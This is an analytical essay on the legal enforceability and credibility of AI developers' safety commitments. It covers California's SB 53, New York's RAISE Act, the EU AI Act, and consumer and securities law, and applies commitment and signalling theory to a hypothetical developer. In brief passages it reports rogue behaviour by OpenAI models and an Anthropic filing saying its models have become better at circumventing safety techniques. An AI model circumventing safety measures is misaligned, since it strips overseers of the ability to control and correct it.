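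OpenAI's statements could also be grounds for a case, separate from its conduct. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the safety report that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites that phrase in its account of how OpenAI evaded its rules. If the framework required misalignment safeguards and OpenAI hadn't activated them, the phrase was inaccurate. OpenAI could answer that it had explained in the same report which safeguards it considered necessary, and that its reading of the framework was honest and reasonable. That would be a decent defence to a charge of misleading the public, but not to a charge of failing to comply with the framework, because the good-faith exception doesn't cover compliance.

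Altman's post was, if anything, too alarming. He wrote that the model "hits" the High level, while OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence of this and was treating the model as High as a precaution. Outsiders would have learned more from the report about how dangerous the model was.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no charge, settlement or ruling over the release appears to have become public since. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) covered rogue behaviour by OpenAI's models, and experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the safeguards against misalignment. A similar complaint today would also raise the question of which document the law covers, because OpenAI has since published a separate governance framework to comply with SB 53.

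The dispute shows that the law is weaker when a framework is vaguer, because a company can more easily defend its conduct as consistent with one reasonable reading of it.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to make it more like California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. False statements count as violations, and the state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

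In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories with the most capable models write a safety framework, follow it and report to the European Commission's AI Office. A developer that breaks the code doesn't automatically break the act. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Judging by the figures in Rijo, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.2 billion, and 3% of that is roughly $1 billion.

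The Commission can also fine a company for answering its requests with incorrect or misleading information. Under the AI Act, the information a developer gives the regulator, much of which is confidential, therefore matters more than its researchers' public statements. California's ban, by contrast, covers statements to anyone.

### Consumer-protection law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its 1983 policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

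Privacy policies are a useful precedent. For years most American companies had no general duty to publish one, but if a company published a policy and then ignored it, the FTC treated that as deceiving its users. In 2014 Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled people by saying their messages would disappear, when recipients had several ways to keep them. A voluntary safety policy could lead to the same kind of case. If Tarn told hospitals that it tested every model with outside experts after it had stopped doing so, the FTC could call the claim deceptive even if no hospital's contract mentioned testing.

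The FTC has limited powers over a first offence. It usually gets an order against the company and can seek civil penalties if the company then violates that order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated an earlier order on privacy. Proving that a safety claim affected customers' choices could also be harder than in a privacy case. People care who can read their messages, but most subscribers have probably never considered how a developer tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

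California's Unfair Competition Law also allows private suits. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the activist Marc Kasky accused Nike of lying in press releases and letters about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected its statements because they were part of a public debate. The California Supreme Court held that they were commercial speech because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to sell its products. The state may ban commercial speech that is false or misleading. The parties settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether the claims were false. In 2004, California voters changed the law so that private claimants must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. A customer who paid more for an AI model because of a false safety claim might still qualify, but an activist like Kasky would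 not.

By the same reasoning, a developer's description of its own filters in a sales presentation is commercial speech, while an executive's argument that Congress should regulate AI is political speech, which has much stronger protection. Many blog posts by AI companies contain both, so a court would have to classify each claim separately.

European consumer law comes closer to enforcing safety policies directly. Under the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a business that breaks a code of conduct it has told consumers it follows can be found to have misled them. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision. A promise to test every three months could qualify, unlike a promise to take safety seriously.

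### Securities law

Investors have stronger remedies than the public, and three court decisions largely determine how far those remedies extend to statements about safety. Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule in American securities law, covers false statements and misleading half-truths about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. It applies to shares in both private and listed companies. The claimant must show that the defendant intended to deceive or was reckless.

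In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only the person or body with "ultimate authority" over a statement "makes" it under this rule. Investors had sued an investment adviser over misleading prospectuses it had helped prepare for a group of mutual funds. The funds were legally separate from the adviser and had issued the prospectuses, so the adviser was not the maker. The majority compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who may choose the words but doesn't decide whether to deliver them.

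A researcher who drafts three paragraphs of Tarn's safety report is like a speechwriter, and the report is Tarn's statement. When she posts on her own account, the statement is hers because she decides what to say and whether to say it. But people can also be liable for knowingly passing on someone else's lie. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a banker who had emailed investors false statements written by his boss could be liable for taking part in a fraudulent scheme.

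Companies often phrase safety claims as opinions, such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, and the federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not untrue just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead, however, if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion or what it knew. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

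If Tarn told investors that it believed its filters were adequate but left out that outside testers had just broken them, the opinion could be misleading even if the chief executive sincerely held it. The Court also warned against treating every internal disagreement as an important omission. A company need not disclose one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues approved. By analogy, one researcher's objection would usually not make Tarn's opinion misleading, but it would matter much more if she had run the tests and the people who disagreed with her had not seen the results.

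Many statements about values are too vague to support a legal claim, and courts call them puffery. Hewlett-Packard strengthened its ethics code after a 2006 scandal in which investigators working for it were found to have used deception to obtain the phone records of directors and journalists. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an inquiry found that he had submitted false expense reports to hide his relationship with a contractor. The share price fell and investors sued, arguing that the company had misrepresented its ethical standards. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2017, calling such codes "inherently aspirational" and reasoning that investors could otherwise sue for securities fraud over almost any misconduct. The court added that publishing a code doesn't by itself make it important to investors, because SEC rules in effect require listed companies to publish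 one.

A developer that writes "safety is at the heart of everything we do" is probably as safe from liability as Hewlett-Packard was. A statement that it has tested every model since January is different because someone can check it. A safety policy usually contains both kinds of sentence, so a judge could dismiss a claim about one page and allow a claim about the next. This gives companies a reason to prefer vague language. SB 53 weakens this incentive a little by listing topics that a framework must cover, but it doesn't specify how precise the framework must be.

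### Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's essays

Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had applied to sell shares to the public. The application, called a registration statement or S-1, contains the prospectus. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development a month before the announcement and a second one in November, so he was addressing investors and the wider public on the same subject within a few weeks.

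In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He set out three steps and committed Anthropic to taking only the first on its own. That step was to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. The second step, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, "requires industry-wide coordination", and the third requires coordination between governments. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". A reader who concluded that Anthropic had promised to slow down regardless of its rivals had misread him.

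The prospectus is consistent with this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't pace development alone. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the company as saying that it has advocated "industry-wide standards" so that capabilities don't advance faster than safety work. Anthropic warns investors that such measures, "if adopted, would apply to us" and could affect when it develops or releases models. This warning covers only rules that would also apply to its competitors.

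The two texts differ more on AI that helps to build better AI. Amodei wrote in September that companies must pursue this "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making it the core of the business plan, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company could plan to do something profitable and also want everyone to do it slowly, so this is not strictly a contradiction. But an investor who read only the prospectus would expect Anthropic to press ahead, even though the essay alone might suggest that it would hold back.

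Mowshowitz also complains that the company plays down the danger in the filing. Anthropic warns there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share the concern, but it presents the concern as one that others have raised and doesn't give its own estimate of the probability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points out that Amodei has personally put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Under *Omnicare*, an investor might argue that the milder wording leaves out what the chief executive thinks, but the argument would be hard to win because he has stated the figure in public.

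The company was more specific a week later. In an amendment filed on November 2, it told investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Rijo, reaching that threshold would trigger additional safety rules. The policy is voluntary, but a false statement to investors about how close the company is to a threshold could be unlawful.

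Amodei went further in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), than in the first. He proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and wrote that Anthropic had already taken "voluntary and unilateral actions" towards them. He also revealed a delay in training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). So by the end of November, Anthropic was apparently doing more alone than it had told investors in October it would. It might have changed its position in those five weeks, or its lawyers might have limited the prospectus to the commitments they were sure of.

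Amodei says that Anthropic hopes to "formalize" these steps over time, so they are not yet formal commitments. The current version of the scaling policy dates from July, before either essay. He also says in passing that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI can be built safely, "we would stop". He does not say there who would decide this or on what evidence, so the promise is probably unenforceable.

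The two kinds of text have different legal consequences. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares under a registration statement sue if it contained an important misstatement or omission when it took effect. They don't have to show that the company was dishonest or careless. Directors, underwriters and the officers who signed can be liable too, unless they show that they took reasonable care. The chief executive has to sign, so Amodei could be sued personally over the prospectus. The statutory protection for listed companies' honest forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

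These rules don't yet apply in full to the October text. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the information is incomplete and may change, and that no sale may take place until the registration takes effect. Anthropic filed its third amendment on November 17. If the training delay matters to investors, the company will need to make sure the final version doesn't mislead them about it.

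Anthropic's prospectus must disclose what is important to an investment decision, which is not necessarily what matters most to everyone else. Lansing therefore goes a little too far in calling it a document in which the company is legally bound to tell the whole truth. The company also can't describe something that has already happened as only a future risk. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Facebook for warning that third parties might misuse its users' data when the company allegedly knew that the firm Cambridge Analytica already had. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that misaligned behaviour "could undermine" its research, and Amodei wrote in September that his company had already had incidents similar to one at OpenAI but less severe. Describing such incidents only as a possibility would be risky. Anthropic does report some bad news as fact, for example that its models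 have become better at circumventing certain safety techniques.

An investor who sued over the essays would normally have to rely on Rule 10b-5 and prove that Amodei lied or was reckless. SB 53 may also apply. He published the essays on his own website, but he wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, which the company would struggle to call his private opinion. If Anthropic had never intended to admit them, the attorney general could plausibly treat the sentence as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. His arguments for legislation are political speech and carry almost no legal risk.

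An executive's informal remarks can also become part of the formal record. Federal law restricts what a company may publish to attract investors while its registration is pending. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Google responded by adding the interview to its prospectus, so the founders' casual answers came under the same rules as its accounts. If Anthropic's registration was still pending when the second essay appeared, its lawyers will have had to consider whether the essay could count as an improper offer of shares.

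Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a model could not sue under this duty or Section 11. A successful Section 11 claim would compensate investors for the fall in the value of their shares, but it would not require Anthropic to change how it trains its models.

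## The theory of credible promises and informative statements

Courts rarely order a company to keep a safety promise, so outsiders mostly depend on the company's own reasons for keeping it. A promise is a credible commitment if the promiser will still have reason to keep it when doing so hurts its other interests. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have studied how governments and firms make such commitments, and what listeners can learn from people who are free to mislead them. Most of their examples concern loans, wars and wages, but the reasoning applies to AI developers with few changes.

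### The condition for keeping a promise

A company that considers only its own interests will keep a promise if

p × C ≥ G

where G is what it would gain by breaking the promise, C is what the breach would cost it if outsiders found out, and p is the probability that they would. A company with scruples pays part of the cost even if nobody finds out, so it will resist somewhat larger temptations.

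Suppose that Tarn Labs would earn $40 million more by releasing its model in May with unfinished filters than by waiting. If outsiders discovered the breach, Tarn would lose contracts worth $60 million. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would barely change the calculation. If Tarn expects a 50% chance of discovery, the expected cost is $30 million and it releases the model. At 80%, the expected cost is $48 million and it waits. The break-even probability is 40/60, or about 67%. If the gain rose above $60 million, Tarn would release the model even if discovery were certain, so better monitoring alone would not prevent the release.

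The cost of a breach depends on how much the company values the future. Suppose the contracts bring Tarn $20 million a year, and Tarn has a 75% chance of keeping that business from each year to the next. The contracts are then worth 20 × (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + …), or $60 million. If fiercer competition cut the chance to 50%, they would be worth only $20 million. Tarn would then have much less to lose by breaking its word, even though its customers' views had not changed.

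North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe the same problem among the kings of early modern Europe. A king normally had good reason to repay his lenders, because he could then borrow again. But when an expensive war threatened his survival, he cared less about future loans and more about keeping the money. Some rulers also turned on their creditors after finding richer ones. Reputation may likewise be weakest as a safeguard when AI developers believe they are in a race they could lose.

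### Why a sincere plan can change

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce now but will not be the best one to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with houses on a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But people expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, so they build anyway, and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it.

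The mathematics shows where the plan comes apart. In a model with two periods, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well things turn out. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public's decisions respond. When the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened, so the government picks the π₂ that satisfies

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

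The plan that was best at the outset has to satisfy an equation with one more term on the left:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

This term is the effect of the expected later policy on people's earlier actions. It is zero only if people did not act on their expectations, or if their actions did not affect the outcome. Otherwise, a government that always does what seems best at the time gets a worse result than one that had committed itself to the original plan.

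Tarn's filter rule fits this pattern. In March, the rule helps Tarn win over hospitals and reassure legislators. By May, the hospitals have signed and the legislators have moved on to other issues, so the rule has already brought most of its benefits and is now only a burden to Tarn. A hospital that foresees this will give the rule little weight in March, so Tarn will lose some of the business that a believable rule would have brought.

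Nobody in the story has to be dishonest. Kydland and Prescott stress that they do not assume policymakers are "stupid or evil". Tarn's researcher and its chief executive could both sincerely intend in March to wait for the filters, and the chief executive could change his mind in May for reasons that seem sound to him. Outsiders can therefore infer less about what the company will do from evidence that a speaker is sincere than they might hope.

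### Giving up the option to break a promise

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that people can gain by removing their own choices. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is his limit. But if the buyer has made an enforceable $5,000 bet with someone else that he won't pay more, $16,000 really is his limit, and he only has to show the seller the bet to prove it.

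The seller could escape this arrangement by finding the other party to the bet and paying a modest sum to cancel it. The strength of a commitment therefore depends on how reluctant the people who can release the promiser are to do so. Suppose Tarn signs a contract to pay a group of hospitals $50 million if it releases the model before outside testers have approved the filters. The cost of a breach rises to $110 million, so even a 50% chance of discovery is now enough to make Tarn wait. But if the hospitals are eager to use the model, they may waive the penalty in return for a discount. Tarn would find it harder to get a waiver if it owed the money to dozens of organisations and needed all of them to agree.

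Schelling points out that the "right" to be sued is a power to make promises. Nobody would lend to a company that no creditor could take to court. By the same logic, a developer that labels its safeguards non-binding avoids the legal risk but also loses one way of convincing outsiders that it will follow them.

A company can also pledge its reputation, but only if outsiders learn both what it promised and what it did. In 1950, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give larger sums to countries with sound economic policies. Schelling thought the announcement implausible because the agency had not yet set the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had received a bonus or a cut. He recommended tying a promise to something visible, even if that is not quite what the parties care about, and leaving little room for judgement.

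He also recommends dividing a large promise into small ones. Tarn could promise to publish its testers' results on the first of every month. It would have little to gain or lose by missing a month, and outsiders would have several chances to see whether it keeps its word before the expensive decision in May.

### Whose costs count

The condition for keeping a promise applies to the person who decides whether to keep it. When Tarn's researcher tells an audience that the company "will pause", she risks her own reputation. If Tarn goes ahead, people in her field may trust her less, and she might value that loss at $200,000. The chief executive does not bear that loss. Some listeners might also blame Tarn, but if that added $1 million to the cost of a breach, the expected cost at a 50% chance of discovery would rise only from $30 million to $30.5 million, which is still less than the $40 million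 he would gain by releasing the model.

She can change his calculation only through something she controls. Suppose she promises to resign if Tarn releases the model early, losing her would cost the company $30 million, and the chief executive thinks there is a 40% chance she means it. Her promise adds $12 million to the expected cost of an early release, bringing it to $42 million, so he waits. Her promise has to satisfy the same condition. If resigning would cost her $500,000 in unvested shares, she will keep her word only if staying would hurt her at least as much. She could not break the promise unnoticed, because everybody would see whether she had left.

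An executive's remarks can push the company in either direction. When Tarn's chief executive says that it will not fall behind its rivals, he may mean to reassure, but the remark works as a commitment to race because investors hear it too. If a pause would now cost Tarn $10 million in lost investor confidence, the gain from releasing early grows from $40 million to $50 million. At an 80% chance of discovery, releasing early has an expected cost of $48 million, so Tarn would have waited before the remark but would now go ahead.

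### Rules that the promiser can rewrite

North and Weingast argue that a rule has quite different effects depending on whether the ruler can easily revise it. In 1617, King James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London at 10% interest for one year. When the year ended, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown later cut the rate to 8% on its own authority, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In a sense, James never defaulted, because he kept changing the terms.

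An amendment clause gives a developer a similar way out. If Tarn's board changes the filter rule just before the release, everyone will know, but customers who would have cancelled their contracts over a breach may only grumble about a change of rule. If the amendment costs Tarn $15 million in goodwill, it will amend the rule whenever it expects to gain more than that. The rule had looked strong enough to hold unless Tarn stood to gain more than $48 million by breaking it, but the clause lowers that threshold to $15 million. In general, the strength of a rule depends on whichever would cost the developer less, breaking it or amending it.

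A waiting period would close most of the gap. If amendments took effect six months after publication, an amendment in May would not permit a release until November, too late to beat the rival. Tarn could then gain the $40 million only by openly breaking its rule. Kydland and Prescott similarly suggest that Congress pass economic policy rules that take effect after two years. They also want simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. Anthropic's policy has no waiting period for amendments.

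England's solution, after the revolution of 1688, was to require Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. The Crown also could no longer dismiss judges at will, and it set aside particular taxes to pay interest on new long-term loans. Parliament had removed two kings within living memory, so William III had reason to take the arrangement seriously. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. War with France explains why the government wanted the money, but not why lenders were willing to provide so much. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to trust the government's promises. This is plausible, but so many institutions changed at once that we can't tell from the figures how much Parliament's veto contributed.

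Requiring a second person's approval makes a promise more credible only if that person wants something different from the one making the promise. Members of Parliament represented people with wealth to lose, so they had reason to refuse when the Crown wanted to cheat its creditors. If Tarn's directors own shares in the company, they stand to gain from the early release as much as the chief executive does. Likewise, requiring board approval makes Anthropic's policy harder to change only if the directors would refuse an amendment the chief executive badly wanted.

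### When a rigid promise does harm

A promise that nobody can change may force the company to do something bad. Suppose that in June, Tarn discovers a flaw in the model it already sells, and attackers now get past that model's filters once in every 50 attempts. The new model's unfinished filters fail once in every 500. Replacing the old model would make the public safer, but the rule forbids it because outside testers have got past the new filters. The people who wrote the rule did not think of this case. Tarn could withdraw the old model and sell nothing, but hospitals that depend on it might suffer.

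Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that leaders in the United States and other countries almost always kept a way to back down from their Cold War threats, because the worst outcome was being dragged into the wrong war. This contradicts the common view that they made their threats believable by removing that option. If he is right, outsiders should expect AI developers to avoid rigid promises too, and all twelve of the policies that METR compared do provide for changes. The analogy is imperfect, since a company can usually recover from an unnecessary pause, while a country may not recover from a nuclear war. Developers often reply that a pause could let a less careful competitor take the lead, which would be harder to undo.

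Whether a rigid rule is better depends largely on how often it is wrong compared with how often it is merely inconvenient. Suppose Tarn wants to depart from the rule ten times. In seven cases it only wants to beat a rival, and departing from the rule would cause 10 units of harm each time. In the other three the rule is mistaken, and following it would cause 15 units each time. A rigid rule would then cause 45 units of harm, and complete freedom 70. If the rule were instead mistaken in seven cases and inconvenient in three, a rigid rule would cause 105 units and complete freedom 30. AI changes quickly, so safety rules probably go out of date faster than most. But the commercial temptation to break them is very strong, and a company that wants to break a rule will tend to believe that the rule is mistaken.

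The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in every case from rules that specify in advance different responses to different circumstances. Tarn could add that it may replace a model already on sale with a safer one if its testers confirm that the new one is safer. OpenAI's escape clause, which depends on what rivals release, is a rule of the second kind. But Schelling warned that any visible loophole weakens a commitment, and a condition such as not "meaningfully" raising the risk leaves the company to judge whether it has met it.

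Someone outside the company could decide whether an exception applies. After 1688, the English government could still act in a crisis if Parliament agreed. Kydland and Prescott would also allow rapid changes in emergencies. An outside body with the power to suspend Tarn's rule would preserve most of the flexibility without letting Tarn treat its own convenience as an emergency. The body would need enough technical knowledge to decide well and quickly, and Tarn would have to trust it with confidential results.

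### What listeners can learn from cheap talk

Most remarks by staff at AI companies are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making them and they bind no one. They can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and wants somewhat different things. They showed that the speaker can't credibly report exactly what he knows. At best, he can credibly say which range it falls in, and the ranges can be narrower when his interests are closer to the listener's.

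In an example using the standard version of their model, Tarn's chief executive knows how dangerous an AI system is on a scale from 0 to 100. A legislator, who at first considers every level equally likely, wants to set the strictness of a regulation equal to the danger. The executive wants it set 10 points below the danger. If she believed exact figures, he would understate the danger by 10 points, so she can't take them at face value. She can still learn something if he says "low" for any danger below 70 and "high" for any danger above it. On hearing "low" she sets the strictness at 35, the middle of that range, and on hearing "high" she sets it at 85. When the danger is exactly 70, he wants a strictness of 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. At any other level, the correct word gets him a strictness closer to the one he wants.

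"Low" covers more than two-thirds of the scale, so a reassurance from someone who wants less regulation is much vaguer than an admission of danger. If he wanted the strictness to be only 1 point lower, he could credibly distinguish up to seven levels. If he wanted it to be 25 or more points lower, she would learn nothing from what he said.

The researcher may be able to convey more than the chief executive if she wants roughly the same regulation as the legislator. But her interests are harder to identify than his. She might own shares in Tarn, or want a larger budget for her team, which would give her a reason to exaggerate the danger.

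*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* uses the term "verifiable disclosure" for cases in which people can withhold facts but can't lie about them. Economists analyse these cases separately from cheap talk. If outside testers sign their reports, Tarn can decline to publish one but can't alter it. A listener who knows the report exists can draw her own conclusions if Tarn doesn't publish it.

### Signals that cost something

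A costly signal is informative because sending it would not be worthwhile for someone who did not mean it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who can't tell which applicants will be worth 1 unit to the firm and which 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but each unit of it costs the weaker applicants 1 and the stronger ones half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If that amount is between 1 and 2 units, only the stronger applicants find it worth getting, so the employer can tell the two groups apart.

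A signal can't separate careful developers from careless ones if it costs both the same, however expensive it is. Suppose a reputation for care is worth $10 million to an AI developer. Admitting outside testers with the right to publish costs Tarn, a careful developer, $4 million, mostly in staff time. It would cost a careless developer $15 million, because the testers would find problems that delayed its releases, so only Tarn admits them. A $2 million advertising campaign about safety costs both the same, so both would run it, and it wouldn't show which one was careful. If a careful reputation became worth $20 million, the careless developer would also gain by admitting testers, and admitting them would no longer be a reliable sign of care.

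Spence noticed that signals can be wasteful. In his example, when half the applicants are strong, everyone would be better off if nobody studied and the employer paid them all the average of 1.5. Outside testing is less wasteful because it can find faults as well as serve as a signal.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways governments can show they are serious. They can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to move troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a public threat that voters will remember. Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions* that scholars had often confused signalling with commitment before Fearon drew the distinction.

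The difference matters to an outsider trying to predict Tarn's decision in May. Tarn can't recover the $4 million it spent on testers in January, so the payment itself gives it no further reason to wait, though it is evidence about what kind of company Tarn was then. Tarn pays the $50 million penalty in the hospital contract only if it breaks its word, which gives it a reason to keep its word in May. Fearon found that leaders in his model do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. The equivalent risk for a developer is being stuck with a promise that has become harmful.

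Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model, but that result is fragile. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that bluffing becomes possible when a signal both costs money at once and makes fighting more attractive, as mobilising an army does by making victory more likely. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs are paid later whatever happens, like the yearly expense of keeping testers in the building. Reducible costs are paid up front but can be recovered by keeping the promise, like a deposit. Instalments can bring back the problem of time inconsistency, because a company that has announced five years of outside testing may be able to stop paying after one.

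### How far a statement should change an outsider's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how informative a statement is. It is the probability that someone would make the statement if a claim is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim is false. To update a belief, an outsider multiplies her starting odds by this ratio. If she thinks Tarn is as likely to wait for its filters as not, her starting odds are 1 to 1.

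| What she observes | Probability if Tarn will wait | Probability if it won't | Likelihood ratio | Her new belief that Tarn will wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher says "we will pause" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Asked directly, the researcher won't say it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Tarn signs the contract with the $50 million penalty | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 91% |
| Tarn doesn't sign such a contract | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 34% |

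The researcher's statement is weak evidence because she would probably make it whether or not Tarn is going to wait. If Tarn is going to release early, she may not know this yet, or she may be repeating the policy. The contract is strong evidence because Tarn would almost never sign it if it weren't going to wait, even though it would sign only half the time if it were. Part of the contract's strength comes from the penalty, which gives Tarn another reason to wait.

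Her silence should change a listener's estimate of the chance of a pause much more than her reassurance would. Almost everyone in her position would say "we will pause" if it were true, so a refusal to say it should lower the estimate from 50% to 20%. This applies only if someone asked her and she was free to answer. If Tarn's lawyers have told all staff to say nothing about releases, a listener would learn little from her silence beyond that instruction.

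A burden that falls equally on honest and dishonest speakers doesn't make a statement more informative. If giving the talk became so tiresome that the researcher was half as likely to give it in either case, the probabilities would be 0.45 and 0.3, and the ratio would still be 1.5. This is Spence's condition in another form. A statement against interest, which harms the speaker if people believe it, is persuasive to the extent that someone would be less likely to make it if it were false than if it were true.

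Outsiders usually have to guess these probabilities, and strong conclusions are sensitive to the guesses. If a Tarn that won't wait would sign the contract 20% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio falls from 10 to 2.5, and the new belief that Tarn would wait falls from 91% to 71%. The result also depends on the starting belief. Even with a ratio of 10, someone who had put the chance that Tarn would wait at 10% would reach about 53% after seeing the contract.

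Several weak statements can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. If twelve researchers each make a statement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and each reached her view separately, the combined ratio is 1.5¹², or about 130. A listener who began at even odds should then be about 99% sure. But suppose all twelve heard the chief executive say at a staff meeting that Tarn would wait, and each would repeat it to anyone who asked. The other eleven statements then add nothing to the first, so the listener should be 60% sure, as she would be after hearing one. If the twelve belong to three teams that each examined the question independently, the combined ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the listener should be about 77% sure.

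An outsider who hears many employees agree should therefore ask each of them how they know, because they may all be relying on one sentence from one executive. Their agreement does still make an early release more awkward for Tarn.

Time inconsistency makes even good evidence of a company's intentions less useful for predicting what it will do. Suppose a listener becomes 91% sure in March that Tarn intends to wait, that such intentions survive a rival's announcement 60% of the time, and that a company without the intention never waits. The chance that Tarn will wait in May is then only about 55%. A report of fact doesn't lose value in this way. If the researcher correctly says in March that attackers got past the filters last week, it will still be true in May that they did.

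## Experiments on who keeps a promise and what breaking one costs

Economists have paid students to make promises to one another with no contract or reputation behind them, and most of the students kept their promises. This suggests that people often keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. Political scientists and marketing researchers have measured the penalty for breaking a promise by asking people how they judge leaders and companies that do so.

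### Promises between strangers

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, put students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, into anonymous pairs. If player A chose to stay out, each player received $5. If A came in, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it came up 1. If A received nothing, she couldn't tell whether B had kept the $14 or rolled a 1. If B cared only about money, B would never roll, so A should have stayed out.

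Without messages, 20 of 45 Bs (44%) rolled. When B could first write A a note, 28 of 42 (67%) rolled. The share of As who came in rose from 56% to 74%, and the share of pairs in which both cooperated rose from 20% to 50%. When staying out paid each player $7, notes from B still increased the share of Bs who rolled, from 25% to 49%. Notes from A to B made no significant difference.

Across the two versions in which B could write, 38 of the 48 Bs who promised to roll did so (79%), compared with 14 of the 43 who made no promise (33%). Of those who rolled, 73% had promised to, compared with 26% of those who didn't roll, so a promise has a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. That is nearly twice the 1.5 assumed above for the Tarn researcher's "we will pause". But unlike each B, who chose whether to roll, the researcher doesn't control the release.

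These figures don't show that promising made anyone more trustworthy, since trustworthy people may promise more often. Ismayilov and Potters separated the two explanations by delivering only some of the messages, chosen at random, and telling B whether A had received her message. They concluded that cooperative people were more likely to promise, and that the promise itself did not cause the cooperation. In a related experiment, A could ask B for a promise. Asking produced more promises than letting B write freely, but no more cooperation. An outsider who only wants to predict what a speaker will do can ignore this distinction, but a legislator who presses a reluctant executive for a pledge may get one without changing what he does.

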